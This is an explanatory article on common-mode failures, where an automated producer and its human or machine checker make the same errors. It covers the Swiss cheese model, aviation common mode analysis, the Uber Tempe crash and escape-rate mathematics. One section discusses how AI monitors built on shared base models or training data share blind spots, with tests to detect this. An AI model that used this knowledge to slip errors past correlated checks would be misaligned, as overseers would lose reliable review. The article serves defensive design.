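# Common-mode failures in human–automation pipelines: when a checker and an automated producer make the same errors

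## How a producer and its checker come to fail together

In a common-mode failure, two parts of a system go wrong on the same case for connected reasons. The term comes from reliability engineering, the study of how and how often equipment fails, but it applies to any arrangement in which one party does the work and another looks for mistakes. Organisations increasingly give the work to software, such as a program that reads scans, writes code or steers a car. The program is the producer, and the person or second program that looks for its errors is the checker. A human checker is a reviewer.

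Suppose a small firm uses software to draft invoices and a clerk to approve them. The software gets 1 invoice in 50 wrong, and the clerk misses 1 error in 5. Out of 1,000 invoices, 20 contain an error, the clerk stops 16 of those, and 4 reach customers. The combined error rate of 1 in 250 looks respectable, even though neither the software nor the clerk is especially accurate.

An error that gets past the checker is an escape. Multiplying 1/50 by 1/5 gives the right escape rate only under independence, which means that the checker is just as likely to fail on the cases where the producer fails as on other cases. Suppose the firm got its figure of 1 in 5 by watching the clerk correct a trainee's invoices. The figure then describes how often the clerk misses a trainee's mistakes, and the software makes different ones. The software handles the plain invoices correctly, so the errors that reach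 the clerk come from invoices that were hard for the software, and these may be hard for a clerk too. If the clerk misses 3 in 5 of the errors, 12 bad invoices go out instead of 4 (statisticians write the excess as a covariance). If the clerk misses them all, 20 go out, as many as with no review.

Dependence between the producer's errors and the checker's can also help. If software sometimes makes errors such as billing a customer for minus four chairs, almost anyone would spot them, and fewer than 4 in 1,000 would get past the checker.

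### Three routes to a shared error

Sometimes the same cases are hard for both the producer and the checker. Suppose a customer sends a handwritten order with a 7 that looks like a 1. The software reads a 1, and so does the clerk who checks the same slip. The handwriting caused both errors, even though neither reader influenced the other and the clerk may have been paying full attention.

In other cases, both rely on the same faulty source. The software takes its prices from a list that went out of date in March, and the clerk checks the invoice against the same list, so checking more carefully would not reveal the wrong price. The specification (the statement of what the output should be) can also be faulty. If the sales department wrote the discount rule down wrongly, the software will apply the wrong discount and a clerk who checks against that rule will approve it.

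In the remaining route, the machine's output can bias the reviewer's judgement or make the reviewer less careful. A clerk who sees a total already filled in may find it plausible, even though the same clerk would have reached a different figure by adding up the order on a blank sheet. A clerk who has approved three hundred good invoices in a row may stop opening the attachments.

A reviewer is complacent when they check a machine less than its actual reliability warrants. Someone who spends little time checking a machine that almost never fails may be behaving sensibly. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead a reviewer to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something the machine did not flag (an error of omission). Usage varies, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief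 from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "automation bias" to cover both complacency and misplaced acceptance.

Two examples show why it helps to distinguish automation bias from complacency. In Britain, a faulty Post Office accounting system, which involved no AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. In a grave case of automation bias, officials took the system's figures as proof and preferred to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft and fraud, despite substantial evidence against the system. Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, described something closer to complacency in a 2016 email. He had grown so comfortable with the Autopilot driving system that he drove past his exits while absorbed in messages and calls.

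The first fatal American crash involving Autopilot happened weeks later, when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Kahn and colleagues recount that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. His inattention may not fully explain the crash, because a white trailer against a bright sky has low contrast and might have been hard for an attentive driver to see too. An accident can have more than one cause, and an investigator who stops at the first plausible explanation will probably stop at human error.

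A remedy for one route to shared failure may do nothing about another. Diversity means deliberately making the producer and checker differ in data, method, people or tools, with the aim of making them fail on different cases. The checker might phone the customer about the illegible 7, or check prices against another department's list instead of the stale one. A clerk who totals the order before seeing the machine's figure is partly protected from its influence, but can still repeat its pricing errors if both use the stale list.

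### Redundancy in reactors and aircraft

Engineers ran into the same problem with redundancy, the practice of fitting two or more copies of a part so that one can fail without harm. If two pumps each fail once in a thousand demands, and their failures are independent, both should fail together once in a million. That estimate is reasonable for wear that affects each pump at a different time. It is too low when the pumps share a design fault, a maintenance crew with the wrong manual, or a basement that floods. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Many use the term interchangeably with common-mode failure, though some standards reserve "common mode" for parts that fail in the same way and "common cause" for parts that fail from one cause, in whatever way.

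*Update on Common-Cause Failure Experience and Mitigation Practices* (Wood, Muhlheim and colleagues, 2013), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, collects cases from several industries. At the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in 2011, a single tsunami flooded backup generators that were supposed to stand in for one another. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the duplicate probes that measured airspeed.

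Software made common-cause failure a greater worry, because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes from the first day. The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two navigation units running identical code, reused from the Ariane 4, which climbed more slowly. On Ariane 5's first flight, in 1996, a number grew too large for the space the code allowed it. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit shut down within a tenth of a second for the same reason. The rocket then veered and broke up. Nuclear regulators in the United States and Europe now have guidance on common-cause failure, as do the aviation, rail and chemical industries.

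### Defence in depth and the Swiss-cheese model

Safety engineers seldom rely on copies alone. They build defence in depth, using successive layers of different kinds of protection so that no single failure leads to disaster. In *Achieving a safe culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1998) divides the layers into "hard" defences, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns and containment walls, and "soft" ones, such as rules, training and the operators themselves. His diagram of these layers is probably the best known in the study of accidents.

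According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the Swiss cheese model and its critics, the model began one evening in 1987, when Reason and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, were in a pub. Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an air-safety investigator in Canberra, later contributed the comparison to cheese.

The familiar version of the Swiss cheese model dates from *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors that presents each defence as a slice with holes in it. Unlike the holes in real cheese, these keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

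Reason attributes the holes in a system's defences to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts (slips, lapses, mistakes and broken rules) by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, builders, managers and the writers of procedures, and they can lie dormant for years. Some, such as understaffing, time pressure and fatigue, create the circumstances in which people err. Others leave lasting gaps in the defences, such as an alarm that nobody can trust. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target because an organisation can find and repair them before anything happens, whereas a particular slip is hard to foresee.

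In the invoice firm, a clerk who approves a batch unread commits an active failure. The manager who allowed forty seconds per invoice created a latent condition, and so did whoever chose to use one price list for both drafting and checking. Strictly, the firm has only one slice, the clerk, because the software's errors are the hazard. People who say such a pipeline has two layers are counting the producer's accuracy as a protection against its own errors.

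### Why the holes line up

The picture doesn't show why the holes line up, and readers have often assumed that it happens by chance. Perneger's 2005 survey, *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, describes the holes as opening and closing "at random" until they all line up. If that were true, multiplying 1/50 by 1/5 would be valid.

In hospitals, safety checks often fail together. *Swiss Cheese Model*, an entry in the patient-safety glossary of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. Three checks guard against it: conventions for marking left and right on X-rays, the surgeon's signature on the patient's skin when they first meet, and a later review of the records and the mark. In an emergency, the surgeon may first see the patient in the operating room, already unconscious and with no signature on the skin,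 after a hurried technologist has mislabeled the X-ray or hung it backwards. The model pictures each check as a slice of cheese and its weaknesses as holes, and here the emergency has opened a hole in every slice. AHRQ adds that the slices line up "distressingly commonly" in health care, more often than they would if the holes were independent, and that a single slice may be all that protects the patient from harm.

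In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who has proposed a rival method of accident analysis, criticized the Swiss-cheese model. In her view, which Larouzee and Le Coze quote, the model assumes that barriers are independent and that whether their holes line up is partly random. She also called it a restatement of Heinrich's domino model of the 1930s, in which each event triggers the next. *Linate and Überlingen*, a study whose title refers to a runway collision at Milan in 2001 and a mid-air collision over southern Germany in 2002, objects that many accidents in European airspace have a core set of common causes, whereas authors use the Swiss-cheese model to convey the bizarre way in which weaknesses coincide.

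In 1998, before most of this criticism appeared, Reason argued that the layers of a well-defended system are spread throughout an organisation, so only something equally widespread can weaken them all. He thought the most likely cause was the organisation's safety culture. A poor culture produces more slips and broken rules, lets lasting gaps develop and, worst in Reason's view, leaves known gaps unrepaired. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, for example, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in Singapore, but the group treasurer later said that there was always something else more pressing.

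That argument suits a nuclear plant better than it suits a clerk and a program. The parts of a small pipeline are closely connected, and anything they both use can make them fail together, such as a price list, a smudged order, or the figure already on the screen. This can happen even in a firm with a good safety culture, because its price list may still be wrong.

In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Hopkins (2023) defends Reason's model against its critics. He rejects the comparison to dominoes because a falling domino is sufficient to bring down the next, while in Reason's model the failure of one barrier normally leaves the next one standing. Each failure is necessary to the accident, since any one working barrier would have prevented it. Hopkins concedes in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but he writes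 that "this is not the fault of the model".

The Swiss cheese model, which pictures safeguards as layers with holes, is adequate for investigating an accident. The holes have already lined up, so an investigator looking for barriers to repair does not need to know how unlikely that was. Someone designing a pipeline does need to know, and the likelihood depends on how the layers are connected. A model that leaves out this connection omits what the designer most needs.

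### Counting slices

The omission matters most when an organisation decides to add another layer of checking. Suppose the invoice firm hires a second clerk, who also misses 1 error in 5. Multiplying again gives 0.8 uncaught errors per 1,000 invoices instead of 4. But if 3 of the software's 20 errors come from the stale price list, which both clerks also use, neither clerk will catch those 3. One clerk then lets through these and a fifth of the other 17, or 6.4 in total. Two clerks let through about 3.7 and three about 3.1, but the figure cannot fall below 3 however many clerks use that list.

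The only direct evidence suggests that most people who know the Swiss cheese diagram would not respond to it by adding another slice. Perneger showed the diagram without its labels to people in health-care quality and safety, and analysed the answers of the 85 who said they knew it well. When asked how to make the system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice (they could tick both). The respondents were volunteers, the questionnaire was untested, and ticking a box is easier than defending a budget. Still, the result counts against the idea that the diagram by itself leads people to add layers. The survey's main finding was that experts disagree about what the diagram means. Fewer than a third recognised an active error as one of the holes, and about half read the arrow as the path from hazard to harm.

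An extra layer can also do damage. To protect nurses from interruption while they gave out drugs, hospitals put them in high-visibility vests marked "do not disturb", or in something like a phone booth. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker writes in *Pure Reason*, his obituary essay on Reason, that interruptions became more likely because colleagues could now find the nurses. He gives no figures. Reason himself called defences in depth "a mixed blessing" because they make a serious accident much less likely but also hide the system's workings from the people who run it, and because people easily stop being afraid when accidents are rare.

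### What Reason claimed for the model

Other critics object to the model's structure. Erik Hollnagel, another safety theorist, classed it as "complex linear", one step below models in which causes and effects act on one another. Dekker finds it static because it shows defences already full of holes and little of how they wore away, although Reason once drew a mouse nibbling at a slice. A more practical complaint is that the diagram doesn't specify what counts as a slice or a hole in a real workplace. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that its looseness lets engineers, managers and regulators talk about the same accident, and that the model did much to shift attention from the individual at the controls to the organisation. They also suspect that some critics had rival methods to sell, but acknowledge that Reason and Wreathall had their own consulting business.

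Reason's own later remarks were modest. In 1997 he worried that the pendulum "may have swung too far" towards looking for causes remote in time and place from the accident. In 2006 he conceded that standard scientific methods could not refute the model, because no crucial experiment could count against it. He said he had never intended it as that sort of scientific model. In 2008 he still considered it systemic, but thought that there is no single right view of accidents and that practical usefulness matters more than a "mostly unknowable" truth.

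Those terms are reasonable for a diagram that helps people discuss an accident, but an escape rate of 1 in 250 is a claim the firm can refute by counting the wrong invoices that reach its customers.

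## Finding what the checker shares with the producer

The firm can find its real escape rate by counting, but only after the wrong invoices have gone out. It can spot some shared weaknesses much earlier by listing what the software and the clerk each rely on and comparing the two lists. The procedure below is a simplified version of what safety engineers do for aircraft. It doesn't produce a number, and for a pipeline as small as the invoice firm's, it fits on one sheet of paper.

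1. Name the harmful output. For the invoice firm this might be "a customer receives a bill that is too high". A bill that is too low also costs money, but it needs a separate sheet, because customers complain about the first kind and may keep quiet about the second.
2. List the classes of error that would produce it, such as a misread quantity, an old price, a missing discount or another customer's order. The clerk may be a good check on one class and no check at all on the next.
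3. Draw who sees what, and when. The slip goes to the software, the software's total goes to the screen, and the clerk looks at the screen. Does the clerk also see the slip, and if so, before the total or after it?
4. List everything each layer depends on: documents, data, programs, training, instructions, time, and the people who supply them.
5. Mark whatever appears on both lists, after tracing each item back a step. The clerk's printed price sheet looks separate from the software's database until someone mentions that the office prints it from that database every January.
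6. For each marked item, ask what single fault in it would defeat both layers, and note which class of error would then get through.

Many of the marked items will be harmless. The software and the clerk both need electricity, for example, but a power cut stops them both, so no invoice goes out. The dangerous faults are those that leave both layers working but wrong, as an out-of-date price list does. Where a missing output is harmful, as with an aircraft's controls, a shared power supply is dangerous too, so it stays marked.

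The fourth step is probably the easiest to do badly, because people leave out what they take for granted. The clerk's forty seconds per invoice belong on the list. If the clerk learned the discount rules from the colleague who set up the software, that belongs on the list too.

### Common mode analysis in aircraft and cars

Aircraft certification formally requires this kind of analysis. For large airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) states in *AC 25.1309-1B* that no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, and that any catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning about one in a billion per flight hour or rarer. Designers normally meet this limit through redundancy and calculate the probability with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

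According to *Methodology for the Common Mode Analysis* (2007), a figure calculated by assuming that failures are independent is too optimistic when they are not. Common mode analysis is used to produce evidence that the failures are independent.

The current method is in an appendix to ARP4761A, a recommended practice that the engineering society SAE published in December 2023. The Certification Management Team describes the method in *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, which sets out a common reading of the rules by the Brazilian, European, American and Canadian authorities. Engineers first collect "independence principles", the claims of independence on which the design relies wherever a failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. They then adapt a general table of possible common causes, from mistaken requirements to errors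 in manufacture, installation and maintenance, into a questionnaire for the project. They apply the questionnaire to every claim and record what each common cause would do and what would stop it.

An advantage of starting from claims rather than parts is that somebody can challenge a written claim, such as the invoice firm's "the clerk will catch pricing errors". But the questionnaire may not cover a dependence that nobody thought to make a claim about. The authorities therefore want manufacturers to use a method that also identifies new principles, and expect that most will need to work up from shared resources as well as down from the catastrophe.

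They also found the appendix thin on development errors, which are mistakes in requirements, design or implementation that are in the product from the start. They recommend assessing these separately, and several points in that assessment apply well beyond aircraft, including how much protection a given difference provides. If two flight controllers run code translated by different compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine instructions), a bug in one compiler will not defeat both controllers, but a mistake in the source code or the requirements still will. Similarly, rewriting a requirement as a diagram does not make it independent of the original. The authorities therefore prefer differences high up in the design, which tend to protect against more kinds of error.

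In aviation, the equivalent of a checker is a monitor. The same development error must not be able to affect both a function and its monitor, including the monitor's response to a fault. If a monitor correctly detects a fault but switches to a backup with the same fault, the problem remains.

The level of detail in the diagram also matters. An analyst who draws the flight computer as one box will not see a fault that disables both normal control and the function that should take over from it. But if every filter and limiter has its own box, the analyst will find each one simple and sound, and miss the errors in how they interact. In the invoice firm, a single box for "the software" is too coarse if reading slips and looking up prices can fail separately.

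If there is no practical remedy, the manufacturer must record the remaining exposure and justify it. The authorities concede that the assessment is "inherently subjective" and set no fixed pass mark. They want manufacturers to involve the regulator early, because a late disagreement could mean redesigning the aircraft.

Failures can also cascade from one part to the next. The *System Safety Assessment Course* (2008), course notes by the British consultancy R.G.W. Cherry & Associates, classifies both cascading and common mode failures as types of common-cause failure inside a system. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 instead treats cascading failures, in which the failure of one element makes another fail, as separate from common-cause failures. Its dependent failure analysis covers both. Two elements are free from interference if neither can make the other fail, but they count as independent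 only if the analysis has also ruled out common causes.

The distinction is useful for human review. The stale price list is a common cause, while a wrong on-screen total that influences the clerk is a cascade.

When the safeguard is a person, the FAA asks the manufacturer to verify that the system gives the warning the crew is supposed to act on, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. If the crew's action passes these checks, the analysis may assume they will take it. If it fails, the manufacturer must change the task or the system. The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew error. This all-or-nothing credit may suit a pilot responding to a clear alarm, but it is a poor fit for the clerk, who sees no alarm and at best misses 1 error in 5.

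### Separate organisations, one model

IEEE 1012, a software engineering standard for verification and validation, recognises three kinds of independence between the checker and the producer: technical, managerial and financial. Roughly, the checkers should not be the people who built the software, take orders from them or depend on them for a budget.

These requirements are stand-ins for what the organisation wants, a checker that fails on different cases from the producer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that the stand-ins stop working when both sides use AI. Two organisations can have separate staff, managers and money but license the same language model (an AI program trained on large amounts of text), adapt the same base model, or use models trained on the same public code. In his view, they then meet the standard despite sharing blind spots.

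A defender of the standard could reply that two firms running one model were never technically independent. This reply is fair when both firms know which model they are running, but weaker when the overlap lies in training data that neither can inspect. Ghanem argues analytically and reports no experiment. He calls it a hypothesis that models from one family will fail together when they are used to write, defend and attack the same software, though he cites measurements on pairs of models that suggest this.

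He proposes examining each pair of producer and checker along six dimensions. Several of his tests measure the coincident-failure ratio on a probe set of cases with known errors. This ratio is the observed escape rate divided by the rate expected if the producer and checker erred independently. Other tests use canaries, harmless items planted to see where they turn up.

| Dimension | What producer and checker may share | Test |
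|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Overlapping training data, such as public code and documentation | Disclosure of how far the training data overlap; canaries planted in public sources |
| Model lineage | The same base model, a common "teacher" model or the same family of designs | The coincident-failure ratio; how often the two make the same mistakes |
| Training procedure and vendor | The same safety training and evaluation tests | The ratio for models from different vendors; judging work with its authorship hidden |
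| Tools and context | The same instructions, look-up sources and scanners | An audit of the configuration; canary instructions hidden in the inputs |
| Method of checking | Both learned from data, where one could have used fixed rules or a proof | The ratio for each class of error; a map of the classes that rule-based tools cover |
| Basis of the check | The same expectation or written specification, which may differ from the real need | Review of the specification by whoever owns the requirement; canaries aimed at the requirement itself |

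Buying the checker from another vendor changes the third row and part of the second. If the invoice firm replaces its clerk with a program from a different company, the two programs may still share the stale price list and the mistaken discount rule. The firm can find these two overlaps itself without knowing how either model works, but to find overlaps in the training data, it depends on what the vendors will disclose.

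The sources a system looks up can also mislead human reviewers. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how a system can attach documents that do not support its answer, making the answer look authoritative. A reviewer who sees only that the machine has listed a source has not checked the answer independently. The diagram of who sees what should therefore record whether the reviewer opens the document.

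Ghanem thinks a person and a model are likely to share fewer errors than two similar models, because people and models are trained so differently. He also thinks this advantage is easy to lose. A reviewer who reads the model's verdict before forming a view may adopt its assumptions, even if the reviewer is formally independent.

### Who looks first

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, examined the question of order in breast screening. A program marks possible signs of cancer on an X-ray, and a specialist called a reader decides whether to recall the patient for tests.

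In the parallel structure, the reader examines the X-ray alone, then reconsiders it after seeing the program's marks. A sign of cancer goes unnoticed only if the reader and the program both miss it. The reader alone still decides what a sign means, so the program doesn't protect against a reader who notices a tumour but judges it harmless.

In the sequential structure, the program marks the X-ray first, and the reader then looks at the X-ray and the marks together. This is faster and makes fuller use of the program. But the reader's whole judgement may depend on the marks, including how carefully the reader looks at unmarked areas.

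The tool was meant to support the parallel structure. Users were told emphatically not to treat it as a diagnostic system, and it showed its marks on low-resolution copies of the X-rays to reinforce the message. Strigini and colleagues still doubted that the parallel model described what readers did. There may be nothing in a clinic or a trial to stop readers from looking at the marks early, and they might do so without realizing it. An experienced reader may also notice a feature and interpret it in a single act, leaving no point between the two tasks when the marks can safely be consulted. Even a reader who follows the intended order may judge a spot differently because the program marked it.

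They did not observe readers switching from one structure to the other. They argue that nobody could rule this out, so an analyst needs a model that allows for any influence of the machine on the reader, including none. That seems the right default for any review in which the reviewer can access the machine's answer.

The change could happen at the invoice firm because the software's total is already on the screen when the clerk opens the file. Under the written procedure, the clerk adds up the order and then compares the result with that total. On a busy afternoon, though, the clerk might glance at the total, add up the larger items until the sum looks about right, and tick the box. The firm's records would show the same tick as for a full calculation. An analyst drawing this pipeline should go by what the screen displays at each moment, and draw the check as parallel only if the software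 hides its total until the clerk has entered one.

Even a strictly parallel check does not help with a tumour so faint that both the program and the reader are likely to miss it.

### The Tempe crash, layer by layer

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in enough detail to apply the six steps to the software and its operator.

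The harmful output is a car that keeps going towards a person in its path. The software could cause this by failing to detect the person, misclassifying her, wrongly predicting her path, or detecting the danger too late. Uber was also worried about the opposite error, braking hard for something that was not there, and this concern influenced the design.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It repeatedly switched her label between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. The design did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

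The software did not place her in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second without giving a warning. Uber had built in this delay to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe.

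The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's software took control. The companies gave two reasons, both of which a list of shared dependencies would have included. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between their commands. Uber resolved the conflict by disabling Volvo's system, which was the checker. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the car's own braking avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

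Until the autumn of 2017, a second operator sat in the passenger seat, following the car's path on a laptop and noting unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the note-taking, and it gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed the company to run more cars. The NTSB thinks the second operator provided another chance to spot a hazard and a reminder to the driver to pay attention.

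The remaining operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and did not look up until about 1 second before it.

The crash happened at night, but the evidence suggests that darkness was not a common cause of the software's and the operator's failures. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that the streetlights lit the woman's path well enough, and the NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. The software failed because of how it handled changing labels, a difficulty people don't have. The operator was not watching the road, but an attentive one would have been a suitable checker for this error.

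Supervisors were supposed to catch lapses like hers. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even this limited checking identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Nobody had reported the operator in the crash, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings.

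The second operator and the driver's attention each appear more than once on the resulting map. The second operator had watched the road and had also been the colleague best placed to report a driver using a phone, so leaving that seat empty also weakened supervision of the driver. Uber relied on the driver's attention when it delayed the braking, chose not to brake merely to soften a crash, disabled the Volvo's system and removed the second operator. A single fault, the driver looking down, therefore left nothing to correct the software's error. Given how often this driver looked down, there was roughly a one in three chance that she would be doing so when an emergency began at a random moment.

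The FAA's checks on crew action do not apply to test cars, but a paper review using them would have revealed the same weakness. The only warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to react. The operator had to notice the danger unprompted, and she had no indication that the software had reclassified the object ahead several times in the previous five seconds.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture, which fits Reason's account of widespread holes. The map points to something more specific that Uber could have changed, and Uber had all the information it needed by the autumn of 2017. Hindsight makes this easier to see, because before the crash the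 operator's attention would have been one entry on a longer list.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 after changing several of these connections. It moved its radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command would take priority, so that both could run at once. It removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in the car. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Uber's software and the Volvo's emergency braking still act through the same brakes, so both rely on maintenance to prevent a brake failure that would defeat them.

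## Calculating how many errors pass both

A list of shared dependencies helps a designer find errors that could get past both the software and the clerk, but it doesn't show how many will. For the invoice firm, multiplying the two error rates gave 4 escapes in 1,000 invoices. To see how the true number could be 12, suppose that 900 of the 1,000 orders are typed and 100 are handwritten. The software makes errors on 2 of the typed orders and 18 of the handwritten ones. The clerk misses 15% of errors on typed orders and 65% of errors on handwritten ones.

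The firm had measured the clerk on a trainee's invoices. The trainee made mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of order, so nine-tenths of the mistakes were on typed orders, and the clerk's overall miss rate was 20% (0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 65%). The software makes nine-tenths of its mistakes on handwritten orders. Of its 20 errors, 2 are on typed orders and 18 on handwritten ones, so on average 12 escape (2 × 15% + 18 × 65%). The clerk's miss rate for each kind of order is unchanged, but most of the errors are now on handwritten orders, where the clerk misses more.

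### The product and the covariance

The general formula uses two probabilities for each case x. The producer gets the case wrong with probability b(x), and the checker misses an error on it with probability t(x), so an error escapes with probability b(x) × t(x). Let E[ ] stand for the average over all cases, with common cases counting for more than rare ones. The escape rate is then E[b × t]. Statisticians define the covariance of b and t as E[b × t] − E[b] × E[t], and rearranging this gives:

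escape rate = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

For the invoice firm, the first term, the simple product, is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, and the covariance is 0.008. Their sum is 0.012, or 12 escapes in 1,000.

The covariance is positive when the producer tends to err on the cases where the checker tends to miss errors. It is zero if either one is equally reliable on every case. For example, a clerk who missed 20% of the errors on every kind of order would let through 4 errors, no matter how unevenly the software's errors were spread across those kinds.

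The formula assumes that t(x) is the same whether a person or the software made the error, which may be false. Given the same smudged slip, a trainee might enter an absurd total and the software a plausible one, and the clerk would catch the absurd one more often. An analyst can allow for this by doing the calculation separately for each type of error.

Nobody can measure b and t for every invoice. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, suggest grouping cases into classes, multiplying the two failure rates within each class and adding the products, weighted by how common each class is. The calculation for typed and handwritten orders did this. Their review concerns pairs of programs doing the same job, and they say a regulator can treat the sum as a "claim limit", the best reliability anyone may claim for the pair. The true figure is probably worse,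 because each class still contains easier and harder cases. Some handwritten slips are easy to read, and both the software's errors and the clerk's misses will cluster on the others.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

The theory behind the formula grew out of a plan to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the results. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked how often such programs would fail together if the teams worked separately. For each input x they defined θ(x), the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. Later authors call this the input's difficulty. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives:

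probability that both fail = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, so programs written in complete isolation will, on average, fail together more often than the product predicts, unless all inputs are equally difficult. Knight and Leveson later found such an excess of joint failures in an experiment with separately written programs.

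Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the result with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and the same one always applies to both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

The excess can be far larger when failures are rare. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini give a contrived example with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of the work and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Two randomly chosen programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the 0.0034% obtained by squaring 0.58%. If the first program has failed, the input must be one of the other four, and the second program then has a 64% chance of failing too.

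A low error rate is therefore no evidence of independence, as Eckhardt and Lee state explicitly. They also calculated how many programs would have to vote to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, if the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. Five would be enough if failures were independent, but seventeen are needed under the spread of difficulty they assumed.

These results are averages over all the programs that people might have written, so a particular pair may do better or worse. The model also uses the same difficulty function for both programs, which is reasonable when two teams do the same job. But reading an order and checking someone else's reading are different jobs, so the producer and the checker each need their own function.

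### When the covariance is negative

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance, which is negative when the inputs that are harder than average for one method tend to be easier than average for the other. If the invoice software read handwriting perfectly and made all 20 of its errors on typed orders, the clerk would miss 15% of them, or 3 errors, one fewer than if their errors were independent.

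A designer who could count on a negative covariance could use the simple product as a safe estimate. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify this assumption for a real system and suspect the result may be little more than a mathematical curiosity. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in one set of experimental data and a negative correlation in another. The negative result came from an experiment with planted errors, which the later review calls rather contrived. A person checking a machine may well differ from it more than one program differs from another, which is a reason to measure the covariance rather than assume its sign.

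Using different methods can reduce joint failures even if the covariance stays positive. When the methods are equally reliable on average, theory predicts that two programs built by different methods will fail together less often than two built by the same method. When one method is much less reliable, the mixed pair can fail together more often than two programs built by the more reliable method. Suppose the invoice firm replaces its clerk with a checker who misses 60% of each kind of error. The covariance falls to zero, but 12 incorrect invoices in 1,000 still get through.

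### Upper and lower bounds

If the covariance is unknown, the two failure rates still set limits on how often both parties fail together. They cannot do so more often than the more reliable one fails alone. If the rates add up to more than 1, some overlap is unavoidable. With p₁ for the producer's error rate, E[b], and p₂ for the checker's average miss rate, E[t], the limits are:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ escape rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

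Mathematicians call these the Fréchet bounds. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies them to pairs of language models that judge the same claims. If one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but could do so up to 5% of the time if they are not. For the invoice firm, the limits are 0 and 20 escapes per 1,000, so even exact accuracy figures for the software and the clerk barely narrow down how many errors pass both.

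Gorbett and colleagues also write the joint failure rate in terms of the correlation ρ between the two parties' errors:

joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Correlations in this formula can look reassuringly small to a manager used to correlations that run up to 1. With rates of 2% and 20%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.29, and at that value all of the software's errors escape.

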